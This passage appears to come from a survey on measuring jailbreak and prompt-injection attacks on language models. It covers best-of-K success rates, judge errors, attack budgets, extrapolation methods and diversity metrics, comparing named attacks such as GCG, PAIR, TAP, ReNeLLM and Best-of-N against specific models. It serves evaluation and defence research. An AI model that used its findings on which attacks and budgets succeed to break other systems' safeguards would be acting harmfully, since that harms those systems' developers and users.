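A judge's false positives accumulate in the same way. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed responses, and its mistakes are independent. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one mistake on a request is $1-0.98^{50}$, or 64%. The tester would therefore report a 64% success rate even if no attack had worked, the same rate as in the first row of the table. A tester can't tell from the best-of-50 rate alone whether the model complies 2% of the time or the judge errs 2% of the time.

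To keep false successes below 5% of requests over 50 attempts, a judge must have a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. Few published judges come close to that on the checks described earlier. A judge's mistakes aren't fully independent, since a judge that wrongly marks one response to a request as a success will probably do the same with similar responses. Clustered mistakes affect fewer requests, so 64% is the high end for a judge with a 2% error rate.

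*Escaping Alignment* repeatedly sent slightly altered versions of 400 AdvBench requests to small Qwen models and had two automated judges score the same responses. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of them as harmful, and HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.3%. In a blind check of 500 responses from one of the models, a human reader agreed with only 14% of Granite's flags, compared with 79% of HarmBench's. About 100 attempts were enough to jailbreak that model on even the hardest request according to Granite, but it would take an estimated 20,000 according to HarmBench's classifier.

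### The best of 392 responses against one

Chouldechova and colleagues take their example of a mismatched comparison from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. The paper's method, Generation Exploitation, varies the settings that control how the model picks each word. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, the gradient search described earlier.

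For each request, Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed that one. GCG ran for 500 steps per request and got one response, to the last string it produced. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%, so Generation Exploitation could reach its 89% success rate even if it rarely works on any single try.

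GCG might still be the weaker method. A fairer test would have collected responses to 392 of the 500 strings GCG produced during its run and counted the best one. Without that test, the 58-point gap combines the effect of the method with the effect of 391 extra attempts, and testing more requests would not separate them.

### Asking again in the same words

If extra attempts raise the score of almost any method, a method should at least beat plain repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues tested plain repetition on Chu and colleagues' 160 requests, sending each one unmodified 50 times to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 2.0. At least one of the 50 attempts succeeded for 83% of the requests.

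Chu and colleagues had reported a baseline of 31% for the same model, but they allowed the baseline one attempt per request and the attacks about 50. Their best attack scored 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the difference between 83% and 88% means little. The larger gaps suggest that many elaborate attacks did worse than asking the same question 50 times.

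The 83% doesn't measure how dangerous Llama 2 is, because the audit of that list found that many of the requests were harmless, and few products run at a temperature as high as 2.0. Nguyen and colleagues avoided both problems by sending the 50-request AdvBench subset to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. With one attempt per request, the success rate was 0% under all three of their judges. With 100 attempts per request, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the trained classifier and 50% under the StrongREJECT rubric.

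Some of the responses that keyword matching accepted were incoherent. The rubric's 50% could also be wrong, since a false-positive rate of only 0.7% would produce it even if the model never complied. However, the informal human reading gave about 42% and mostly agreed with the rubric on individual cases, so the model probably complied at least once with a good share of the requests. One refusal from this model was therefore weak evidence that it would refuse the same request again, though Llama 2 is an old, small model and newer ones may be more consistent.

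Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the unmodified request the same settings and the same number of responses as the attack. An attack with five attempts would then be compared with five repetitions of the unmodified request, as well as with a single one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a stronger baseline, the Best-of-N method, which makes random changes to the text and also needs no skill.

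### A lead of 32 points that became a deficit of 50

Nguyen and colleagues also changed how many attempts two attacks were allowed on Vicuna 7B. In their main test, DeepInception, which wraps the request in layered fiction, got one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests. Rewriting, which rephrases the request over several rounds, ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. When the researchers gave DeepInception five responses per request and cut rewriting to one such search, DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%.

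Lowering rewriting's response limit also left it with a single search from one starting point instead of five. Each revision builds on the last, so a poor start can spoil the whole run, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of having fewer responses. Equal response limits didn't make the total effort equal either, because rewriting also uses the model to rephrase the request and check for refusals. With 50 requests and no repeat of the full experiment, the exact figures could shift by several points, but chance is unlikely to explain a swing of 82 points.

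DeepInception's rise fits the arithmetic above. If every response had an independent 32% chance of success on every request, five responses would have succeeded on about 85% of requests. The measured rate was 66%, which suggests that some requests were much harder than others or that the five responses were similar.

### Eleven methods with equal budgets

He and colleagues ran a broader test in 2026. They allowed each of 11 methods up to 100 *target calls*, meaning responses from the target, per request, and each method stopped at its first success. Refusals, blocked messages and responses that a method used for practice all counted, and a batch of ten responses counted as ten. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, two open models from OpenAI, and GPT-4o.

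On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of 200 HarmBench requests after five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. The evidence for TAP's early lead is stronger than the evidence for its later deficit, because the first gap is 34 requests and the second is nine. On GPT-4o, however, TAP still led after 100 calls, by 85.0% to 54.5%.

Averages over all five targets, on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, show the order changing several times.

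| Target calls allowed | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 33.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM, which has a language model rewrite the request and place it in a new setting, ranks first of the eight methods He and colleagues compared at every number of calls tested. PAIR starts last, rises to third at five calls and ends sixth. Best-of-N, which needs no attacking model, ranks second at 100 calls.

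Fixed templates are hard to plot on such a curve because each set has a limited number of them, so He and colleagues reported one success rate for each whole set. A single template from the CodeAttack set succeeded on 62% of the HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B with one call, more than PAIR or Best-of-N did within ten calls. The full set of eight templates had an average success rate of 90.7% across the five targets.

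A comparison can still be unfair when every method gets the same number of calls. When He and colleagues replaced the attacking model with another of similar size, most methods' average on HarmBench moved by about five points or less, but AutoDAN's rose from 27.7% to 49.0%. The main results also rely on one automated judge. A method that uses all 100 calls gives that judge up to 100 chances to err, while ReNeLLM gave it far fewer because it usually finished within a few calls.

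### What to count

He and colleagues chose target calls because every method that attacks a model from outside has to make them, and anyone can count them. Companies also limit how fast customers can send messages and may suspend accounts that keep sending suspicious ones, so each call adds to an attacker's risk of detection.

Counting only target calls understates how many model calls some methods make. Before ReNeLLM contacts the target, its attacking model may rewrite the request several times until the result passes a check. The next table gives, for each of four methods, the smallest limit on target calls at which it reached 60% on Llama 3.1 8B and the average number of calls it made to its attacking model within that limit.

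| Method | Target calls allowed | Average attacker calls |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 |

No row is best in both columns. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot would probably prefer ReNeLLM, since an attacking model can run on a private computer where the chatbot's developer can't see it. Attacker calls matter more to a tester who has to pay for them, or to anyone attacking a downloaded model, since no one can impose limits or close accounts.

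Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, put every kind of work on a single scale by counting floating-point operations, or FLOPs, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. For a model with $N$ parameters that processes $L$ tokens, the cost is roughly

$$C \approx 2NL$$

A 200-token response from a model with seven billion parameters takes about 2.8 trillion operations. A single GCG step takes far more, because it calculates gradients and tests 128 candidate strings. Counting calls to the target would not show this difference, since each step needs only one full response. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, where designers ask how much effort a break-in takes as well as whether it is possible. A defence that makes attacks take too much effort to be worthwhile could then be as good as one that makes them fail.

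On Qwen2.5 7B, GCG needed an average of about 400 trillion operations per request to reach a 50% success rate, while PAIR needed 39 trillion and randomly chosen templates needed 23 trillion. After ten steps, the success rate was 73% for GCG, 97% for PAIR and 94% for templates. PAIR therefore had a higher final success rate than templates but needed more computation to reach 50%. GCG got 500 steps in the comparison with Generation Exploitation, so its results after only ten are little guide to how it does with more computation.

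Counting computation can also mislead when the target models differ in size. GCG needed about 20 times as much computation to reach 50% on Qwen2.5 7B as on the 0.5B version. But the larger model takes about 14 times as much computation per token, so much of the increase would appear even if the attack needed the same number of steps on both. And a customer who attacks a model through a company's service doesn't supply that computation.

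Outsiders can't calculate the figure for most commercial models because the number of parameters is secret. The figure can also leave out the work that went into finding a ready-made attack. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), an earlier paper that also counts FLOPs, points out that looking up a finished jailbreak in a table would register as zero operations. It argues that such attacks have limited value because developers will soon block them. That may be true of a well-known template, but an attacker who keeps a template secret can use it for longer.

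Money is a single unit that can cover computation, access fees and people's time. Ehghaghi and colleagues note that operations convert into GPU-hours or dollars once the hardware and its price are known. Their GCG runs took three to ten hours on one GPU for 200 requests, and their PAIR and template runs took half an hour to an hour. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, GCG would cost 3 to 10 cents per request and the others 0.5 to 1 cent. Few attackers would care about that difference, and an hour of a skilled person's time would cost far more. But prices change, so a cut in a provider's fees would make an old attack look more efficient.

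The unit used to limit an attack should depend on the attacker in the threat model. Counting calls to the target model suits an outsider who may lose an account, and measuring computation suits someone running an open model on limited hardware. When an attack takes experts weeks to develop, only money or hours will account for most of the effort.

### Stopping at the first success

Many tests stop retrying a request once the judge accepts a response. This saves money without changing the best-of-K rate, since one success is enough. A single run also gives the whole curve, because a request that first succeeded on the seventh attempt counts as a failure for every budget up to six and as a success from seven on.

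Results at five calls favor TAP and those at 100 favor Best-of-N, so reporting only one point on the curve can favor either method even when the figures are accurate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, recommends choosing the budgets before the test and reporting the results as a sequence.

Stopping early also lets researchers measure speed. He and colleagues report the average number of target calls per request, counting each failure as 100 calls, the maximum allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, Rainbow Teaming and Best-of-N both succeeded on 96.0% of the HarmBench requests, but Rainbow Teaming averaged 17.9 calls and Best-of-N averaged 27.4. Raising the limit to 1,000 would change these averages, because each failure would count ten times as much.

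Stopping at the first success hides how reliable an attack is. One that worked on the seventh attempt might work every time from then on or only once in 100 tries. Stopping early also makes the judge's mistakes harder to correct. If the judge wrongly accepts the third response, the run ends, even if the tenth attempt would have succeeded. A stricter judge could later reject the third response, but it would have no further responses to assess, so the corrected success rate would be too low.

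### How precise a best-of-K rate is

Fifty attempts on each of 100 requests produce 5,000 responses, but the sample size for conclusions about requests in general is 100. If the attack succeeds on 64 of the requests, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. More attempts per request won't remove the uncertainty that comes from testing only 100 requests.

He and colleagues estimated this uncertainty with a bootstrap. They drew 2,000 new lists by picking requests at random from the original list, with repeats allowed, and recalculated every method's curve on each. The curves kept their general shapes, but the intervals of some methods overlapped at particular budgets, and He and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences there. Because all the recalculations reuse the same responses and verdicts, the intervals don't show how much a new run or another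 judge would change the result. Ehghaghi and colleagues partly addressed this limitation by running each combination of model and attack with ten random seeds.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Testing several hundred requests with 1,000 attempts each takes hundreds of thousands of attempts, so researchers try to predict the result from a smaller test. They can underestimate the risk from the requests that matter most if they simply estimate each request's success probability $p$ from its first 100 attempts and put it into $1-(1-p)^K$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts. For example, a request with a true success probability of 0.5% per attempt has about a 61% chance of never succeeding in 100 attempts. The estimate of $p$ would then be zero, and so would the predicted chance of success for any $K$, although the true chance of at least one success in 1,000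 attempts is over 99%.

There is an exact way to use the data for smaller budgets. If $c$ of $n$ attempts on a request succeeded, the chance that $K$ of those attempts, picked at random, include a success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{K}\bigg/\binom{n}{K}$$

If two of 100 attempts succeed, this estimator gives a 75% chance of at least one success in $K=50$ attempts, compared with 64% if we treat the observed 2% as the true success rate of each attempt. The estimator is correct on average over many such tests, but $K$ can't exceed the number of attempts already made.

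Going further requires an assumption about the requests that haven't succeeded yet. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* why those requests determine the shape of the curve. The chance that any single request keeps failing shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over a list shrinks far more slowly, because a few requests with tiny success probabilities keep failing after the rest have succeeded. Schaeffer and colleagues found such a group of hard requests for most models in data from Best-of-N attacks. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where every request succeeded within the budget and the success rate had risen faster than the usual pattern predicts.

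Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a method of prediction called SABER. They assume that the success probabilities of the requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They fit it to the number of successes on each request, so a request with none counts as probably hard instead of impossible. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) had fitted the same kind of model and let the number of attempts vary between requests. SABER's most accurate version then starts from the rate measured after $n$ attempts and predicts the rate after $N$:

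$$\widehat{\text{ASR}}_N = 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat{\alpha}}$$

The estimate $\hat{\alpha}$ is low when many requests have probabilities near zero. Suppose an attack has succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 attempts and $\hat{\alpha}$ is 0.3. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the remaining 40% by $0.1^{0.3}$, or about 0.5, so the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 80%. If the 95% interval for $\hat{\alpha}$ runs from 0.2 to 0.4, the prediction runs from 75% to 84%. That range leaves out the uncertainty in the 60%, which also comes from a limited list of requests.

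Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, using 159 requests from HarmBench. SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious approach. In the worst case, it predicted 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attack needs to reach a given success rate. It predicted that random text changes would need 466 attempts to reach 95% on Llama 3.1 8B, and they needed 484.

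In the same experiments, a model trained to write adversarial strings beat random text changes on the first attempt against GPT-4.1 mini but had fallen behind by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the trained model had succeeded on 75% of requests and random changes on 93%.

Predictions further ahead are less reliable. SABER's formula implies that the share of requests on which no attempt has succeeded falls at a steady rate set by $\alpha$, but *Escaping Alignment* reports that the rate of decline keeps increasing. When 100 attempts were used to predict the results of up to 10,000 on two Qwen models, the beta model's estimates of this share were typically off by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. An alternative model, which assumes a different spread of success probabilities, was off by a factor of about 1.2. The end of the curve is also unreliable for any finite list of requests. Once attacks have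 succeeded on all the others, the rate depends on the single hardest request, so it reflects that request more than the model under attack.

All such predictions assume that the thousandth attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the developer notices the attack and blocks it or closes the account, the real success rate will be lower than predicted. False positives raise the predicted rate, because SABER is fitted to the judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. A judge that wrongly accepts one failed response in 1,000 would add at most about ten percentage points to a best-of-100 rate, but over 1,000 attempts it could produce a 63% measured success rate for an attack that never works.

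## How to measure the diversity of attacks

An attack method that succeeds on 90 of 100 requests may have used the same trick 90 times or a different trick each time. The success rate is the same in both cases, but a developer who wants to fix the model learns far more from the varied attacks. Researchers therefore also measure diversity, a term they use for at least four different things.

### Wording, tactic, subject and weakness

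Attacks on a publisher's chatbot that must not reveal who committed the murder in a novel can differ in wording, tactic or subject. "Who killed the count?" and "Which character murdered the nobleman?" differ only in wording. Asking outright and pretending to be the novel's editor are different tactics. Attacks differ in subject when they seek different forbidden information, such as the culprit's name and the author's home address.

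The last kind of diversity is in which weaknesses of the target the attacks exploit. A tester might pretend to be the editor, the publisher's lawyer or a member of staff, and all three attacks might work because the chatbot accepts whatever users say about themselves. Asking for the answer in Welsh might work for an unrelated reason, such as a filter that works only on English text.

Defenders care most about weaknesses because each one needs its own repair. If the chatbot stops trusting claims about identity, hundreds of attacks may fail at once, but the Welsh one will still work. *AutoPI*, which tests prompt injection, expresses this as a worst case. Let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios a target survives when the attacker may use only class $c$ of technique. If a test covers the classes in $S$, out of all classes $\mathcal{C}$, then

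$$\min_{c \in S} R_c \;\ge\; \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} R_c$$

so leaving out a class can only make the target look safer. The paper cites a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived 60% of scenarios against an adaptive attacker that could choose its own techniques. Against an attacker restricted to one particular technique, it survived only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently spent too many of its attempts on others.

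Training a model to resist a narrow set of attacks can even make it more vulnerable to others. *AutoPI* cites another experiment, in which researchers trained a model against attacks that clustered around two templates. The success rate of a family of attacks absent from the training then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Weaknesses are also the hardest of the four to observe, because they are in the target, while wording, tactic and subject can be read from the attack itself. The most direct test is to repair the target against one attack and see which others stop working. But outsiders can't retrain a closed model, and even a developer may learn little from a crude repair. A filter that blocks every question about murder would stop all the attacks on the chatbot without showing which of them shared a weakness. The common measures of diversity therefore use the text of the attacks, or labels assigned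 to them, instead.

### Word overlap

The simplest measure, self-BLEU, adapts a score for machine translation. It treats each attack as a translation and the other attacks as the reference versions, and calculates how much of its text also appears in them. In the version that looks only at single words, the overlap for attack $x$ is

$$p_1(x) = \frac{\sum_w \min\big(c_x(w),\, \max_{x' \neq x} c_{x'}(w)\big)}{\sum_w c_x(w)}$$

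where $c_x(w)$ is the number of times word $w$ appears in $x$. Averaging this over all the attacks gives self-BLEU, and subtracting the average from 1 gives a diversity score. Fuller versions also count shared phrases and adjust for length.

Suppose one attack on the chatbot is "Please tell me who killed the count" and another is "Kindly reveal which person murdered the nobleman". They share one word in seven, so their diversity score is 0.86, although both use the same tactic of asking directly. If the second attack were "For a play, tell me who killed the count", the score would fall to 0.24, even though the tester would be trying a different tactic.

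Self-BLEU remains popular despite this. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which has a language model write attacks in the voices of invented people, uses the single-word version as its main measure, to match earlier work. *VERA-V* (2025), a method for attacking models that accept images, reports a self-BLEU of about 0.44 as confirmation that its attacks have not collapsed into one type. The figure shows that the attacks don't repeat each other word for word, but they could still share a single tactic.

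### Distance between embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $x_i$ is the list for attack $i$, scaled to length 1, then the similarity of two attacks is $K_{ij} = x_i^{\top}x_j$, and the average distance between $k$ attacks is

$$\bar{d} = \binom{k}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\,(1-K_{ij})$$

This handles synonyms much better than word overlap. *PersonaTeaming* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, adds a similar average for successful attacks and measures how far each one has moved from its starting prompt. Tava's figure, that an attacker kept 61% to 63% of its variety during training, comes from comparing average distances of this kind.

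The measure is also sensitive to length, because longer texts tend to lie closer together. In Tava's data, the shortest third of attack pairs were 0.24 to 0.26 apart on average before any training, and the longest third were about 0.20 apart. The attacks grew during training, to about twice their original length in two of the three runs. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the attacker had kept 68% to 72% of its variety, so part of the apparent loss came from length.

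The distance is also a poor measure of how varied the tactics are. By the end, two of the runs had kept almost the same share of their original distance, 64% and 62%. But in one run, 79% of the successful attacks used a hypothetical or fictional framing, while in the other no tactic accounted for more than 32%. Tava labeled the tactics automatically with the same embedding model, so these figures are only a rough guide. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) argues more generally that rewarding distance between embeddings doesn't necessarily produce variety in the style of attack or the type of risk.

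Most embedding models respond strongly to the subject of a text, so a single template filled with 100 different requests can look varied. *AutoPI* replaces the attacker's goal and any names with placeholders before measuring diversity. Beutel and colleagues designed their measure of style and tactics after an early version of their attacker scored well on the usual measures while using only a few tactics.

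### Filled cells

Another approach is to list the categories in advance and count how many contain a successful attack. If $Z$ is the list of categories, or cells, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of cells in } Z \text{ with at least one success}}{|Z|}$$

Rainbow Teaming's grid works this way, and its 92% is close to a coverage figure. *AutoPI* uses a published taxonomy of prompt injection with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The taxonomy tries to sort attacks by weakness, so each class corresponds to something a model has to do with text, such as working out who wrote it or whether it is an instruction. Some research on the internal workings of models supports parts of the scheme, but *AutoPI* describes it as a simplified account rather than a literal description of what happens inside a model.

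*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) lets the list of categories grow during the search. Its system, built at Google, looks for prompt injections in AI agents. It counts each combination of harmful consequence, injection method and place of injection as one vulnerability if at least one test of it succeeded. The best version found 96 vulnerabilities, but nobody knows how many combinations would work, so the share it found is unknown.

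Coverage gives a cell with one success the same credit as a cell with 500. *ASPIRE* therefore also reports how evenly the vulnerabilities are spread, using two standard formulas. If $p_j$ is the share that falls in category $j$ of $m$, they are

$$H = \frac{-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j}{\ln m} \qquad\text{and}\qquad D = 1-\sum_j p_j^2$$

The normalised entropy, $H$, is 1 when vulnerabilities are spread evenly across all categories and 0 when they all fall into one. The Gini-Simpson index, $D$, is the chance that two vulnerabilities drawn at random belong to different categories. $H$ is more sensitive than $D$ to rare categories and less sensitive to common ones. Across four attacker models, the entropy of injection methods ranged only from 0.77 to 0.79, but the entropy of consequences ranged from 0.59 to 0.90. The model with the lowest consequence entropy used about as varied a mix of injection methods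 as the others, but its attacks mostly caused the same few kinds of harm.

### Two sets of 100 attacks

Suppose two methods each produce 100 successful attacks. Set X contains two groups of 50 identical attacks, and the distance between the groups is 1. Set Y contains ten groups of ten identical attacks, and the distance between any two groups is 0.5.

Each set has 4,950 pairs of attacks. In X, 2,500 pairs contain attacks from different groups, which are 1 apart, so the average distance is $2{,}500/4{,}950$, or 0.51. In Y, 4,500 pairs contain attacks from different groups, but these attacks are only 0.5 apart, so the average is 0.45. By this measure X is more diverse, although it contains two ideas and Y contains ten.

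Y is more diverse than X by number of groups, with ten to X's two. Real attacks are rarely identical, so someone has to decide how close two attacks must be to count as one group. Joining attacks up to 0.4 apart leaves Y with ten groups, but joining attacks up to 0.6 apart leaves Y with one and X with two. Tava treated attacks with a similarity above 0.95 as near-duplicates, but warned that reworded copies of one template can fall below that threshold.

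The Vendi score avoids the need for a cut-off. It is the effective number of different attacks in a set, and its formula is

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by the number of attacks. The eigenvalues add up to 1 and behave like the shares in an entropy formula. The score is 1 if all the attacks are identical and 100 if 100 attacks have nothing in common.

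If similarity is 1 minus distance, X has two eigenvalues of 0.5, so its score is exactly 2. Y has one eigenvalue of 0.55, which reflects what all its groups share, and nine of 0.05. Its score is about 5.35, which is well above X's but well below ten because any two of its groups have a similarity of 0.5.

| | Set X | Set Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise distance | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Groups, joining attacks up to 0.4 apart | 2 | 10 |
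| Groups, joining attacks up to 0.6 apart | 2 | 1 |
| Vendi score | 2.0 | 5.35 |

The Vendi score still depends on the embedding model. If a different one placed Y's groups only 0.1 apart, Y would score 1.65 and rank below X, even though the attacks were the same.

None of these numbers measures how many different weaknesses a set reveals, so they can't determine which set is more useful to a defender. Y reveals five times as many weaknesses as X if every group exploits a different one. But if Y's ten groups all rely on the chatbot trusting claims about identity, X reveals twice as many as Y.

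### What raises a score without adding variety

A method that produces more attacks usually fills more cells, even if its attacks are no more varied. Suppose two methods both spread their successes at random over 100 equally likely cells. With $n$ successes, the expected number of filled cells is

$$100\,\big(1-0.99^{\,n}\big)$$

which is about 39 for 50 successes and 87 for 200. The method with 200 successes appears more than twice as diverse because it ran for longer or faced a weaker target.

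Attackers' diversity can be compared fairly by using equal numbers of successes. *AutoPI* repeatedly drew random samples of 98 successes for each attacker. Before sampling, its own widest search covered 31 of the 34 techniques, and the best of three rivals covered 22. In the samples, they averaged 22.9 and 20.4. The lead shrank from nine techniques to 2.5, which means much of it came from techniques that rarely worked.

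Comparing equal numbers of successes can still favour one style of attack. Each successful attack by PIMiner, *AutoPI*'s best rival, combined several techniques, while *AutoPI*'s attacks were mostly short and simple. On a second benchmark, which compared only eight successes from each method, PIMiner averaged 16.9 techniques and *AutoPI*'s search averaged 8.8. The sample size therefore affects the ranking, much as the number of attempts affects a ranking by success rate.

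Hardly any attacks succeed against very robust targets, which leaves little to compare. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, *AutoPI* reports covering between 25% more classes than its rivals (five against four) and 400% more (five against one), but each attacker had only four to six successes.

Including failed attacks also inflates measured diversity, because random sentences differ from each other as much as any texts do. *ASPIRE* and *AutoPI* count only successes, but this makes the measure depend on the judge's accuracy. If a method makes ten failed attempts in each of 100 cells, and the judge independently accepts each failure with 2% probability, about 18 cells will be counted as filled even though no attack worked. Such mistakes inflate coverage more than the success rate because they can fill cells that have no real successes. *ASPIRE* guards against this by using fixed rules to check that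 the agent took the harmful action.

Different embedding models can also rank the same attacks differently. *AutoPI* measured its samples of 98 successes with two embedding models. Its widest search and PIMiner tied with Vendi scores of 9.7 under the first model. PIMiner led with 13.9 under the second, while three other attackers, including that search, scored between 10.6 and 11.8. The choice of scenarios mattered too. *AutoPI*'s search led under both models when the comparison left out scenarios that the benchmark's stock attack could already break.

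Taxonomies have a different limitation, which is that they give no credit for techniques they don't list. A new kind of attack would either go uncounted or be placed in a category that was already covered. When the taxonomy's designers add the new technique, earlier coverage scores fall. A taxonomy can also favour attackers that were built from it. *AutoPI*, for example, generates attacks from the same 132 sub-techniques that it then counts. To limit this advantage, it had three separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 label each text without being told which attacker wrote it. Only 73% of the successful attacks from one search showed the sub-technique they were supposed to use. The labelling prevents attackers from getting credit for techniques they intended but didn't use, but the categories still come from one taxonomy.

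However, diversity measures based on categories are harder to game than those based on distance. *AutoPI* cites evidence that attackers rewarded for distance learn to change capital letters or add irrelevant opening words, and these changes don't move an attack into a new category.

### Variety and success rate

A search for attacks can refine what has already worked or try something new. *ASPIRE* uses a separate component for each approach and tests them separately and together. The component that refines known vulnerabilities succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the component that looks for new ones succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. Judging by success rate alone would favor the first component, even though it found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities.

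Together, the two components succeeded in 52.4% of tests and found 96 vulnerabilities, so greater variety doesn't have to lower the success rate. However, each component proposes up to eight tests per round, so some of the pair's lead in vulnerabilities may come from running more tests.

*AutoPI* shows a sharper trade-off. One of its strategies, the sweep, tries every sub-technique and reworks the failures, while another keeps rewriting the benchmark's stock attack. The next table compares both strategies with PIMiner and with Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. All four attacked the model Qwen3.6-35B. The success rates come from runs capped at the same total computation, but the technique counts come from runs in which PIMiner and Climbing the Hill had more computation than the *AutoPI* strategies.

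| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 | Techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 |
| AutoPI, rewriting | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 |
| AutoPI, sweep | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |

The sweep breaks the fewest scenarios but covers the most techniques. Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes included a claim of authority, so although it is a strong attacker, it is a poor source of training examples for a developer whose model has other weaknesses.

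The trade-off seems to depend on having a good attack to start from. On the second benchmark, the stock attack broke none of the 41 scenarios. Rewriting it broke 12, and the sweep did only slightly better, breaking 14 and covering slightly more classes.

A single target model can also make a method designed for variety look weak. In the test of 11 methods with equal numbers of attempts, He and colleagues (a different team from *ASPIRE*'s) measured an average success rate of 65.9% for Rainbow Teaming on HarmBench, compared with 81.3% for Best-of-N. But Rainbow Teaming scored zero on one of the five models, gpt-oss-120b. On the other four, it averaged 82.4% and Best-of-N averaged 83.9%. The test also measured how many harmful requests Rainbow Teaming could get models to comply with, whereas its designers had set out to fill a grid with varied attacks.

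Defences can rank differently depending on whether they are judged by the success rate of attacks or by their variety. When *ASPIRE* attacked agents protected by PI-Guard, which screens text for injections, its success rate fell from 52.4% to 42.0%, the largest drop among three defences. MELON, which checks whether an agent's actions depend on the user's task, lowered the rate only to 51.0%. But MELON eliminated 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard, according to *AutoPI*. A company might therefore choose PI-Guard to reduce successful attacks or MELON to reduce the number of distinct vulnerabilities. None of the three defences reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

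### FAR.AI's building blocks

Timm and colleagues built the jailbreaks for their leaderboard from 67 building blocks: 23 core strategies, 21 augmentations, 17 transformations of the text or its medium, and six follow-up messages. Every jailbreak has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. This allows over $10^8$ valid combinations.

That number is a poor measure of how many different attacks exist. Each augmentation is either on or off, so 21 of them can be combined in $2^{21}$ ways, or about two million. The 23 core strategies bring the total to about 48 million, before adding transformations and follow-ups or removing invalid combinations. Adding another augmentation could double the total even if it had no effect on any model.

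Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 combinations. They drew 1,000 at random, spread evenly over the core strategies, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500 by hand. On Grok 4.5, the random set contained 63 universal jailbreaks and the expert set 385. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 18 and 231. The red-teamer reused a small number of effective blocks, so the expert set's counts overstate the number of separate weaknesses.

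When they estimate how much it costs to find a jailbreak, Timm and colleagues correct for this repetition. They measure how similar two jailbreaks $u$ and $v$ are by their shared blocks:

$$\rho_{uv} = \frac{|P^{*}(u) \cap P^{*}(v)|}{|P^{*}(u) \cup P^{*}(v)|}$$

Here $P^{*}(u)$ is the set of blocks in $u$, leaving out any that every candidate contains. The effective number of jailbreaks is then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_v w_v\big)^2}{\sum_{u,v} w_u\, w_v\, \rho_{uv}}$$

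where the weight $w_v$ is the estimated chance that jailbreak $v$ would pass both a quick screening test and a longer test of reliability. Ten equally good jailbreaks count as ten if they share no blocks and as one if they have identical blocks. If every pair has an overlap of 0.5, they count as only 1.8.

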